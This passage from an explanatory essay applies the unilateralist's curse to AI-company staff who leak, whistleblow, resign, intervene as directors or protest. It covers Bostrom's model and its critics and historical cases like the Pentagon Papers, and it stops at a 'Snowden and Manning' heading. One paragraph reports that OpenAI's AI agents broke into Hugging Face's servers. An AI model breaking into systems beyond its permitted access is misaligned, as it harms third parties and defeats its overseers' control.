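# Acting alone for safety: whistleblowing, leaks, resignations, board interventions and protest at AI companies

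## What is the unilateralist's curse, and who can act alone at an AI company?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act for everybody. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that this happens even when all the members mean well, because the member who most overestimates the benefit decides. People in and around AI companies can act for everybody in this way when they leak a document, resign in public, remove a chief executive or block a door in the hope of making AI safer.

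In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to human-level AI and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking. "That's the leak," he said of the document in a podcast interview that NDTV reported. He maintains that such sharing was normal at the company. Now suppose that five people hold a document like this one, and that four would keep it inside the company but the fifth thinks outsiders should read it. The fifth can email it out, and the other four can neither stop the email nor get it back. Bostrom and his co-authors call this a unilateralist situation, in which any one member of a group can bring about or block something that affects everyone, whatever the others think.

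### Who can act alone

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, trains the most capable AI models. Its staff have the most ways to act alone because they see the most. The mildest is an internal report, which means raising a concern with managers, a compliance office or the board without going outside the company. Aschenbrenner had also made one, a memo on security that he shared with OpenAI's board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he received a formal warning for it, and the company later told him that it was a major reason for his dismissal. If his account is right, that was retaliation, which means punishing someone for raising a concern.

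Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. That can be the employer, a government body or the public, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. A whistleblower breaks a duty of secrecy to prompt an investigation but does not object to the duty itself. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whistleblowing from civil disobedience partly on this basis. A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information to an outsider, whatever the motive. An engineer who gives a newspaper proof of a hidden safety failure is both leaking and whistleblowing, while one who hands over a product plan out of spite is only leaking.

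Legal protection depends heavily on who receives the disclosure. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI as saying that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or complain inside the company, but not those who go to the press or to private third parties. Contractors may have the same files as employees, but their protection is less certain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whether to cover them as a central question, because wider coverage would increase accountability but require developers to build more reporting channels.

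Staff can also resign publicly, which means leaving and telling the public why. This requires no confidential papers and nobody's permission, but it can be expensive for someone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise a company, often in return for money or shares). Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, two current employees publicly confirmed some of Coxon's assertions. If enough colleagues join in, this becomes collective action, such as a joint letter, a walkout or a union campaign.

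In a board intervention, directors use their formal powers to change a company's leadership or course. One director can seldom do much, because boards decide by vote. But a majority of a small board can overrule everyone else with a stake in the company, as OpenAI's did when it removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

Outside testers need an invitation from the company. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. It then gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. Testers can publish unwelcome findings or refuse to vouch for a company, but they see only what the company lets them see. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about evidence that the company might have limited this investigation.

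It is not always clear whether someone has acted alone. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job." The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI told the public that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but did not give specifics. If Korbak is right, he did not act unilaterally, because he was sharing what OpenAI wanted him to share.

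Activists can take direct action without anyone's consent, even though they have no company documents to leak and no board vote. Direct action is protest that obstructs or disrupts its target, as opposed to petitioning or persuading.

### How the curse works

Suppose any one of N people can carry out an initiative whose true value for the common good is V*, which is positive if the initiative would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each person has an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error independent of everyone else's, and acts if and only if that estimate is positive. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the journal article that grew out of the working paper, uses F for the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x.

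Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is below zero. A person will wrongly approve of it only if the error is larger than −V*, which is what it takes to lift the estimate above zero. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

All N people avoid the mistake with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them makes it, and acts, is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it, then p is about 0.16. One person deciding alone would get it right roughly five times in six. With four such people P is about 0.50, and with five it is 0.58, even though each is as good a judge as before. Doubling the harm, to V* = −2, makes each person much less likely to make the mistake, but a large enough group is still likely to make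 it.

| People able to act | Chance that someone acts, V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts, V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

Good initiatives don't face a matching problem. If V* = +1 and five people could act, the chance that all five are too pessimistic to do so is about one in ten thousand.

In the model, the curse arises even though everyone wants what is best for all and individual errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The skew toward acting appears only in the group, because the highest estimate decides and the highest of many estimates tends to be above the truth. By contrast, Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, implies that the average view of a large group tends to be close to the truth if each member does better than chance.

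A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. When many bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. The winner bears that loss personally, but when someone acts for the common good and is mistaken, everyone shares the loss.

The plainest real example that Bostrom and colleagues give is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two from England, whose descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The example is imperfect because Austin seems to have been thinking of hunting more than the common good, but it shows why the curse is most serious for acts that nobody can undo, such as leaking a document. Reversible acts are less dangerous, though people waste effort undoing them and may end up repeatedly reversing each other's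 actions.

The same calculation applies to blocking. If an initiative is good, with V* = +1, and any of five people can stop it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 0.58. One of the article's examples is the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members holds a veto. At an AI company, the blocker might be a protester at the door or a safety reviewer whose signature is required to release a model. The curse counts against stopping a release alone as much as against making one alone, so it does not in itself favour caution about AI.

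The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Colleagues who have read the same memos and sat through the same meetings will tend to err in the same direction. If they all made the same error, P would fall to p, and the group would be no more dangerous than one person. Staff at a single company are presumably somewhere between full independence and identical error.

### The principle of conformity

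Bostrom and his co-authors propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. It says that people acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block an action alone, until the curse can be expected to disappear. The paper describes three ways to do this.

One option is shared deliberation, in which the people involved pool their data and reasons. This may resolve the disagreement, but often it won't. Sometimes they can't even try, because they don't know who the others are or because they disagree about disclosure itself. An employee deciding whether to reveal a secret, for example, can't ask everyone's opinion without revealing it.

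A person can also correct their own estimate by imagining that their act is the decisive one. If it is, everyone else who could have acted looked at the matter and held back, which is evidence that the person has overestimated the benefit. Sensible bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions cannot disagree, but real people seldom meet those conditions, so this correction is still useful.

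The remaining route is for people to keep their own opinion of the initiative but let the group, or some authority, decide whether it happens. Nearly any rule could serve, even letting the tallest person decide, because a single decider removes the bias. More plausible rules are to obey existing laws and institutions, to hold a majority vote, or, where a vote is impossible, to act only if a majority would probably have agreed. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 had settled on guidelines. Such rules are deference norms, meaning shared expectations that people will not act on a private judgement unless the group, or an authorised body, agrees with it.

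Bostrom and his co-authors calculated how high a person's estimate of an action's benefit should be before they act, for a group whose members all use the same threshold. They assumed that the true values and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. A member of a group of four whose estimate is exactly 1 should, judging alone, expect a true benefit of about 0.5, because under these assumptions half of any estimate is, on average, error. If that person supposes that the other three estimates were all lower, the expected benefit drops to about zero.

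The correction prevents most of the harmful actions while still allowing most of the beneficial ones. When V* = −1, the chance that at least one of four people acts falls from half to about 9 per cent if they all use the threshold of 1. When V* = +1, the chance that at least one of them acts is still 94 per cent. But everyone has to follow the rule and know roughly how many others there are, and an employee at an AI company may have little idea how many colleagues have seen the same file. Employees also have no direct way to measure the value of a disclosure.

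Much also depends on who gets a vote, real or imagined. The simplest electorate is the people able to act, but Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a case for including everyone the act would affect. At an AI company the two groups could easily disagree, because the employees who hold a document have salaries and shares that depend on the firm, while most of the people exposed to the danger work elsewhere. A wider electorate is also part of the answer to the objection that the principle would have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret US study of the Vietnam War.

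They also concede that conformity makes matters worse where something already holds people back. There are signs of this in the AI industry. If a hundred people could each disclose something, and each did so whenever it seemed good on balance, the model implies that someone nearly always would. By April 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders who raised concerns. The list is not a full count, and nobody knows how many times staff could have spoken up but didn't. Still, 22 cases is a small number for an industry with many thousands of employees, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff act whenever they think it would be good on balance.

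## Which lone acts does the curse argument apply to?

The curse argument has its full force when five conditions hold:

- One person is enough to bring about the result.
- Everyone able to act aims at the common good.
- Their errors are independent.
- The act has the same value whoever does it.
- Nobody can check or undo the act afterwards.

Few acts at an AI company meet all five conditions.

Requiring two people to agree weakens the curse but does not end it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, describes a hypothetical movement that any two advocates could start. Most of them see that it is too early, but two misjudge and start it anyway. In the basic model, with five people and an initiative whose true value is −1, the chance of a mistaken act is 58 per cent if one person can act alone, 18 per cent if two must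 agree, and 3 per cent if a majority of three must agree.

Someone who leaks out of spite or for money may do harm, but the curse does not explain that harm. Bostrom and colleagues attribute such cases to a gap between private interest and the common good. People can also sincerely aim at the common good but mean different things by it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23 per cent wanted it as fast as possible, 28 per cent soon, 42 per cent eventually but not soon, and 7 per cent never. Some of that spread reflects different beliefs about the risks, which the model can represent as error. If some of it reflects different values, there is no single true value of acting for the group to misjudge.

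The curse usually gets worse when the value of an act depends on who does it. According to the essay on digital minds, the least reliable people are the most likely both to act when they shouldn't and to do it badly. An engineer who misjudges whether to release a safety report may also forget to remove the details that would help an attacker.

### Six acts compared

The entries below are judgements about a typical case of each act.

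| Act | One person is enough | Aim is the common good | Errors are independent | Same value whoever acts | Nobody can check or undo it | Does the curse apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Only to raise the matter | Usually | Partly | No | No, managers check it | Hardly, but managers may wrongly block it |
| Report to a regulator | Only to start an inquiry | Usually | Partly | Roughly | No, the regulator checks it | Weakly |
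| Leak to the press | Yes | Not always | Partly | No | Yes | Strongly |
| Public resignation | Yes, for one person's labour | Usually | Partly | No | Partly | Weakly |
| Board vote | No, it takes a majority | Depends on the directors' duties | Little | Roughly | Partly | In a weaker form |
| Blockade | No, but a few are enough | Usually | Little | No | No, police can clear it | Weakly, as wrongful blocking |

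Leaks fit the curse argument most closely, because one person can leak information and nobody can take it back. An editor may refuse to publish, but the leaker can try another newspaper, and Bostrom and colleagues note that one willing outlet is enough. The editors are therefore also in a unilateralist situation.

Reporting to a regulator also takes only one person, but that person can trigger only an inquiry. The regulator can read the evidence, hear the company's side and drop the matter without the public ever seeing the document. A mistaken report wastes officials' time and the company's, but the harm is limited.

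When someone reports a concern internally, the second judge is a manager, who may know things the reporter doesn't. The greater danger is that a manager wrongly blocks the report. Suppose a report has to pass through three managers, any of whom can block it, and acting on it would do good, with a true value of +1. Even if the managers mean well and judge as accurately as anyone else in the model, at least one will wrongly block it about 40 per cent of the time.

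Someone who resigns is mostly withdrawing their own labour, which they are entitled to do, and the company can fill the post. According to the essay on digital minds, lone action can be good when the actor bears the losses and everyone shares the benefits, and giving up a well-paid job comes fairly close to that. A resignation letter that reveals confidential facts is different because it is also a leak.

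Directors on a board act together, so their chance of acting mistakenly is closer to the 3 per cent for a majority of five than to the 58 per cent when any one of the five can act alone. But this assumes that each director judges separately. If all five relied on the same account and made the same error, they would go wrong 16 per cent of the time, as often as a single director.

Protesters who block a door are trying to stop something, so the decision falls to whoever is most pessimistic about it. A few people can start a blockade without asking anyone, but the police can end it and the company can resume work. The more lasting harm may be to the protesters' own cause because, according to the essay, a badly timed campaign can provoke a reaction that spoils later ones.

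### What a second judge adds

The difference between a leak and a report to a regulator is easier to see with numbers. These are an illustration and not an estimate for any real company. Suppose that fifty people could disclose something whose true value is −2, so that the harm is twice as large as a typical error in judging it. Each of them has a 2.3 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that disclosure would do good. The chance that at least one of them discloses is

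1 − 0.97725^50 ≈ 0.68

Suppose harm follows only if a regulator also favours acting, and the regulator's estimate is as noisy as an employee's but independent of it. The regulator makes the same mistake 2.3 per cent of the time, so the chance of harm falls from 68 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If the true value is +2 instead, at least one of the fifty employees will almost certainly disclose, and the regulator wrongly blocks only about 2 per cent of these disclosures.

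The regulator makes more mistakes on close calls. If the true value is −1, someone almost certainly discloses, and the regulator wrongly agrees 16 per cent of the time. If it is +1, the regulator wrongly refuses just as often. This is still far better than letting the most optimistic of fifty people decide.

Newspapers are a weaker check because there are many of them. If a leaker can offer the harmful document to ten editors, each as good a judge as the regulator, the chance that at least one wants to publish it is 21 per cent. Since the chance that someone leaks is 68 per cent, the chance of harm is about 14 per cent, roughly nine times as high as with the regulator.

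The regulator helps only if its estimate is independent of the whistleblower's. An official who sees only the documents the whistleblower picked is likely to repeat the whistleblower's mistake. If the official agrees every time, the chance of harm goes back to 68 per cent.

### Armstrong's response

Many institutions already work like the regulator in this example. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. He imagines a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, even though many others are screening molecules too and the curse seems to be a reason to drop it. His reason is that drug development has many later stages whose whole purpose is to catch side effects. He takes a similar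 view of entrepreneurs. Most of them overrate their ideas, and the curse is a fair warning to each, but society benefits from their attempts.

He argues that societies don't need every individual to judge well. Courts and markets, for example, get useful results from biased people. Even with geoengineering, which a single country could start cheaply, he expects long negotiations in which governments share their estimates.

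Armstrong names three kinds of case where the protection is missing: tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), under-regulated areas and new technologies. His example of a tail risk is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on internal reviews that institutions had designed for ordinary research. The curse is also stronger for tail risks because there is little data on them, so estimates depend on the choice of model and vary widely between people. His example of an under-regulated area is leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s when governments had no effective way to catch pollution. He puts future AI in all three groups.

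The curse argument still applies to leaks, because a mistaken leak can't be caught at a later stage. It also applies to the companies. For new technology, Armstrong gives the example of a large firm that can release a product to a huge number of people before any regulator reacts, and he wants such firms not to trust their own first judgement. So anyone who uses the argument to urge caution on employees should also urge the company to be cautious about its releases.

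Armstrong's drug example also shows that later stages can remove a bad molecule but can't bring back a good one that someone has already dropped. Similarly, a regulator can close a mistaken report but never sees one that nobody sent. If the regulator's check is sound, people should therefore be more willing to report to the regulator than to publish. How sound the check is depends on the regulator's experience, and Armstrong observes that institutions adapt to past problems.

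### What colleagues' silence is worth

In the basic model, each person acts on their own estimate and ignores what others do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that sensible people would not do this even if they could not communicate. The post uses an example from Bostrom and his co-authors, in which scientists have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must each decide whether to publish the discovery.

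Suppose there are five scientists, publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75 per cent of the time. One of them has a favourable impression. Under the correction that Bostrom and his co-authors propose, she imagines that her act is decisive, which it is only if the other four stay silent. If they follow their own impressions, all four must think publication would be harmful. Four unfavourable impressions against one favourable one leave only about a 4 per cent chance that publishing is good, so she should stay silent too.

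But the others can reason in the same way. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, she learns nothing from their silence and has only her own impression to go on, which gives a 75 per cent chance that publishing is good. The post uses a result by the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer to solve this problem. Each person with a favourable impression should act only some of the time, with a probability that makes acting and not acting equally attractive. With fifteen people whose impressions are 75 per cent accurate, that probability is about 15 per cent.

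By the post's formulas, this cuts the chance that the fifteen publish something harmful from 99 per cent to about 43 per cent, but they then fail to publish something good about 18 per cent of the time. On average they are wrong in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent if one of them decided alone and less than 2 per cent if they took a majority vote. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends collaboration.

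The post shows that disaster does not have to become nearly certain as a group grows. This does less to undermine the argument of Bostrom and his co-authors, because a footnote in their 2013 working paper recommends much the same random strategy. For an AI company, the important question is whether real people reason this way. In the studies of juries and auctions that the post cites, they partly did.

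Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the question more directly in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. These included scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, as well as economic games with laypeople. People often acted when their own information suggested only a slight benefit, even though others might have known more, and overall they acted too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced this tendency when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The results suggest that fifty employees with the same file are more prone to the curse than three directors. However, acting in a scenario is much easier than acting on a real file, because participants can't lose their jobs over it.

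Fear also makes silence less informative, so someone at a company where people are afraid to speak should learn very little from the fact that nobody has spoken. In the example of the five scientists, suppose that each of the other four, even when convinced that publishing is right, would do it only one time in ten because of the consequences for their careers. Their silence then lowers the chance that publishing is good from 75 per cent to 71 per cent. If they always acted on their judgement, it would fall to 4 per cent.

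### Counting the people able to act

An employee has to estimate how many others could act, because raising one's threshold and acting at random both depend on that number. The list of people with access to a file is a start, but it leaves out former employees who remember its contents and anyone who could work out the same thing independently. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used, which meant that a bomb might be possible. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. AI researchers at competing companies are often in the same position, because they work on similar models and are likely to find similar faults.

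Some people on the access list should not count in the curse argument. An employee who would never disclose anything adds no risk of a mistaken disclosure, and their silence is not evidence against disclosing. It is harder to decide whether to count someone who considered disclosure early on, decided against it and so never kept a copy. That person can no longer act, but leaving such people out of an imagined vote biases it towards those who wanted to disclose and prepared for it.

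Timing matters too, because people usually keep their access for months and often have to decide when to act. The essay on digital minds points out that being the first to act is some evidence of acting too soon. If a disclosure has to pass through a regulator, the number of people who could disclose hardly matters. In the illustration above, the chance of harm cannot exceed 2.3 per cent however many there are.

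### When everyone reads the same things

Safety staff are unlikely to make independent errors. People who share evidence, concepts and methods can make correlated errors even if they never influence one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers and funders live and work in a few cities, post on the same forums and often date one another. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and the largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is an ethnography of the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Drawing on that study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment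 Research* (2026) describes a risk of "monoculture" and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

Field's survey also supports this. It asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, their agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers averaged 1.3, close to strong disagreement, while academics averaged 2.9 and industry staff 2.7. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, so this is weak evidence about safety staff at the big companies. The safety researchers may also agree with one another because they are right.

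Asking an AI model for a second opinion may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, even though different companies built the models. Newer models may differ, but ten employees who each consult a chatbot probably do not get ten independent opinions.

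Shared errors make lone action less dangerous in one respect. If the fifty people in the illustration fell into five groups, and everyone in a group made the same error, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would fall from 68 per cent to 11 per cent, the same as for five people judging independently.

They also make agreement weaker evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that adding jurors cannot make a majority verdict more reliable than the evidence itself. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a thousand jurors will be misled as easily as twelve. Similarly, if the internal documents on a model's safety are misleading one time in ten, a majority of colleagues who have read only those documents cannot be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however many there are and however carefully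 they vote. Bostrom and colleagues are less worried, citing work that found majority voting can still be reliable when there is some correlation between voters. Dietrich and List object to that kind of work because its models still let the total evidence grow with each new voter, which does not happen when everyone reads the same file.

An employee with doubts would therefore learn more from one well-informed outsider than from a tenth colleague. Consulting the outsider may mean revealing the secret, so Bostrom and his co-authors suggest imagining that outsiders knew it and asking whether most would want it released. But the employee has read the same documents as their colleagues, and may well imagine outsiders who make the same mistake.

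## What do leaks of state secrets teach about disclosures from AI companies?

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues raise his leak as an objection to their own principle of conformity, which asks people to hold back from acting alone. Most people who could have leaked the papers presumably thought a leak would not serve the common good, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Because many people now admire what he did, the principle seems to fail in this case.

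### What Ellsberg did

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned the study in 1967, and 36 analysts, including Ellsberg, worked on it. It filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, and according to Famous Trials the Pentagon made only fifteen copies. Two went to RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the Pentagon. Ellsberg worked there and became one of the few people to read the whole study. According to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*, he was staggered that one president after another had misled the public about why the war was growing and how it was going.

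Daniel Ellsberg began copying the Pentagon Papers in October 1969 with a former colleague, Anthony Russo. He first took them to people in government, and went to a newspaper only after more than a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007) lists Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's security adviser, and Senators J. William Fulbright and George McGovern among those he approached. A senator could have held hearings or read the papers into the record, and the Constitution protects senators from being questioned in court over what they say in the Senate.

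Ellsberg first asked senators to make the Pentagon Papers public, but none of them did. His account, *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in “Secrets”*, gives some of the reasons. McGovern agreed at first, then withdrew after a fellow senator told him that a presidential candidate couldn't do such a thing. Charles Mathias, a Republican, wanted documents about Nixon and had little interest in a history of earlier presidents. Fulbright and McGovern had both mentioned the New York Times as an alternative.

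In March 1971 Ellsberg showed the study to Neil Sheehan, a Times reporter. He held back four volumes on diplomacy between 1964 and 1968 so that nobody could accuse him of harming peace negotiations. He let Sheehan take notes but not make a copy, because he wanted the newspaper to commit itself first. Sheehan copied the study anyway while Ellsberg was away. According to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan lied to Ellsberg. Ellsberg had therefore lost control of the papers before any of them were published.

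The Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers on 13 June 1971, against its lawyers' warnings. Its editors chose 134 documents and wrote their own summaries. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the study, later estimated that they printed about 5 per cent of the material. When a court ordered the Times to stop, Ellsberg gave copies to other newspapers, and each time a court stopped one, another began. On 30 June the Supreme Court lifted the orders by six votes to three. It decided only that the government had not justified stopping publication in advance. Five justices wrote that the government could still prosecute the newspapers.

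Ellsberg had meanwhile surrendered to the authorities. He faced up to 115 years in prison on charges that included theft and violating the Espionage Act, a 1917 law against disclosing defence information. His trial began in January 1973. In May the judge dismissed the case for government misconduct, so no jury decided whether the leak was a crime. Agents working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist in search of damaging material, and the FBI had recorded some of his telephone calls without a court order.

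The damage the government feared from publication of the Pentagon Papers did not appear. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, said in 1989 that he saw no trace of a threat to national security in what the newspapers had printed. *NARA Releases Pentagon Papers 40 Years Later* (Prados, 2011) describes an analysis that compared the government's secrecy claims with the papers and found the claims "exceedingly thin even in 1971". The leak's benefits are harder to measure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it had little or no effect on the rest of the war, which Ellsberg had hoped to end.

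The legal scholar Kitrosser argues in *What If Daniel Ellsberg Hadn't Bothered?* that the main benefit of Ellsberg's leak was that Americans became less willing to believe a president merely because the president had secret information. The leak also prompted Nixon to set up the team that later broke into the Watergate building, a crime that led to his resignation. But Kitrosser says the backlash also produced an influential movement for stronger presidential power. Fifty years later, people who know the case well still disagree about the leak's value, which the curse argument calls V*.

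### Testing the replies

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people may mostly remember the lone acts that succeeded, perhaps because the successes were more extreme, though less frequent, than the failures. They also give the example of Joseph Rotblat, who told colleagues what he had noticed about uranium when war broke out. According to the paper, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project, but Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb.

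The explanation about extreme successes is partly self-defeating. Suppose nine leaks each do one unit of harm and a tenth does twenty units of good. Most of the leakers were wrong, but together the leaks did eleven units of net good. If successes are rarer and larger than failures, the record could favour lone action even though the typical lone actor made a mistake. The explanation works only if people have forgotten a lot of serious harm, and nobody has counted it.

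People also forget the times when someone could have leaked and didn't, because these leave even less of a record than leaks that went badly. Ellsberg worked in the Pentagon in 1964, when officials were planning to expand the Vietnam War while the president campaigned against expanding it. He later said he should have released documents then, before the large deployments of troops.

The other reply is that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers released. This is plausible for the Pentagon Papers. A paperback of the Times reports sold 1.5 million copies, and Kitrosser quotes journalists of the time who described widespread anger at having been lied to. But those people had seen the papers, whereas Ellsberg would have had to guess their reaction beforehand. More seriously, a potential leaker who can choose the electorate can usually find one that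 approves. Bostrom and colleagues mention arguments for widening and for narrowing the vote but do not decide between them. Until someone does, the principle implies that Ellsberg should stay silent if he counts his colleagues and possibly leak if he counts the public.

A better reason to discount some of his colleagues' votes is that they had a personal interest in the outcome, and the principle is for people who act out of concern for the common good. In 1969 Ellsberg and five others at RAND published a letter calling for withdrawal from Vietnam. Kitrosser describes memos sent in reply, in which their colleagues worried about RAND's contracts with the Defense Department and one objected that the signatories had no right to put other people's jobs at risk. The memos were about a letter, but a leak would have threatened the contracts far more.

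Senior officials also had interests of their own in the Pentagon Papers. The study's managers stamped it "Sensitive", which was not an official classification, to signal that disclosure could cause embarrassment. Nixon first thought that the papers mostly hurt his predecessor. He then became afraid that someone would leak his own Vietnam secrets, according to the Miller Center's *The Pentagon Papers*. Some officials had public-spirited reasons for secrecy, such as the fear that foreign governments would stop negotiating in private. Ellsberg was not neutral either. He had come to oppose the war and had already passed classified material to the Times in 1968.

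The people who knew most were less opposed to Ellsberg than the imagined vote suggests. By his account, only he, Gelb and Morton Halperin, who had supervised the study, had read all of it by early 1971, and all three favoured a quick withdrawal. The other two might still have voted against leaking, and Gelb had been reluctant even to let Ellsberg read RAND's copies. But the day after publication began, McNamara told a Times columnist that the newspaper should continue. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, later said he had been glad the papers were public. The senators who turned Ellsberg down were mostly protecting their careers or pursuing other plans, so their refusals were weak evidence against disclosure.

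Ellsberg's case is therefore a weaker objection to the principle than it first seems, provided that the vote is about the common good and excludes people who are defending a contract or a reputation. But someone who wants to leak can easily believe that everyone who disagrees has a bad motive. A leaker applying the test honestly would discount a colleague's vote only if they could point to the interest behind it, and would hold themselves to the same standard.

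### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 The Progressive, a small American political magazine, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out without access to classified documents. The editors believed that nuclear secrecy left decisions to a security elite and shut the public out. Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of a unilateralist situation, because each government that knew the mechanism had chosen to keep it secret, but one magazine could make it public.

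In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the government asked a federal court to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the judge agreed. He accepted that nobody could build the bomb in a basement with the article's help, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war.

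The curse is so strong in such cases because reasonable estimates of the risk can be far apart, and the most optimistic person able to publish determines whether the information comes out. As a rough illustration, suppose that publication is sure to do one unit of good and has a small chance of doing 10,000 units of harm. Someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand expects ten units of harm and won't publish. Someone who puts it at one in a hundred thousand expects a tenth of a unit and will. No evidence available in 1979 could have settled which estimate was right, and Warren remarked that wise and patriotic people held opposite opinions.

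Warren also explained why the Pentagon Papers were different. They were a history of events between three and twenty years old, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no statute specifically forbade their publication. Morland's article fell under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The editors could have argued, without printing the mechanism, that secrecy was failing. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, also urged the magazine to recognise the damage the article could do.

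The editors had a good argument that Morland's article would add little to the danger. In a Minnesota Public Radio (1979) broadcast, The Progressive's editor described how Joe Manning, a Milwaukee Sentinel reporter, had produced an article on thermonuclear weapons after one week in public libraries. If a reporter could do that, so could a government with its own physicists. The physicist Hans Bethe disagreed and told the court that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew the concepts in Morland's article.

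The court order did not keep the information secret. Other newspapers published it, the government abandoned its case, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Restraining one publisher does not remove the unilateralist's curse when many others could publish the same thing. No public evidence links a later hydrogen bomb to the article, but a government that had used it would have no reason to say so. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to judge whether publication was a mistake.

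### Snowden and Manning

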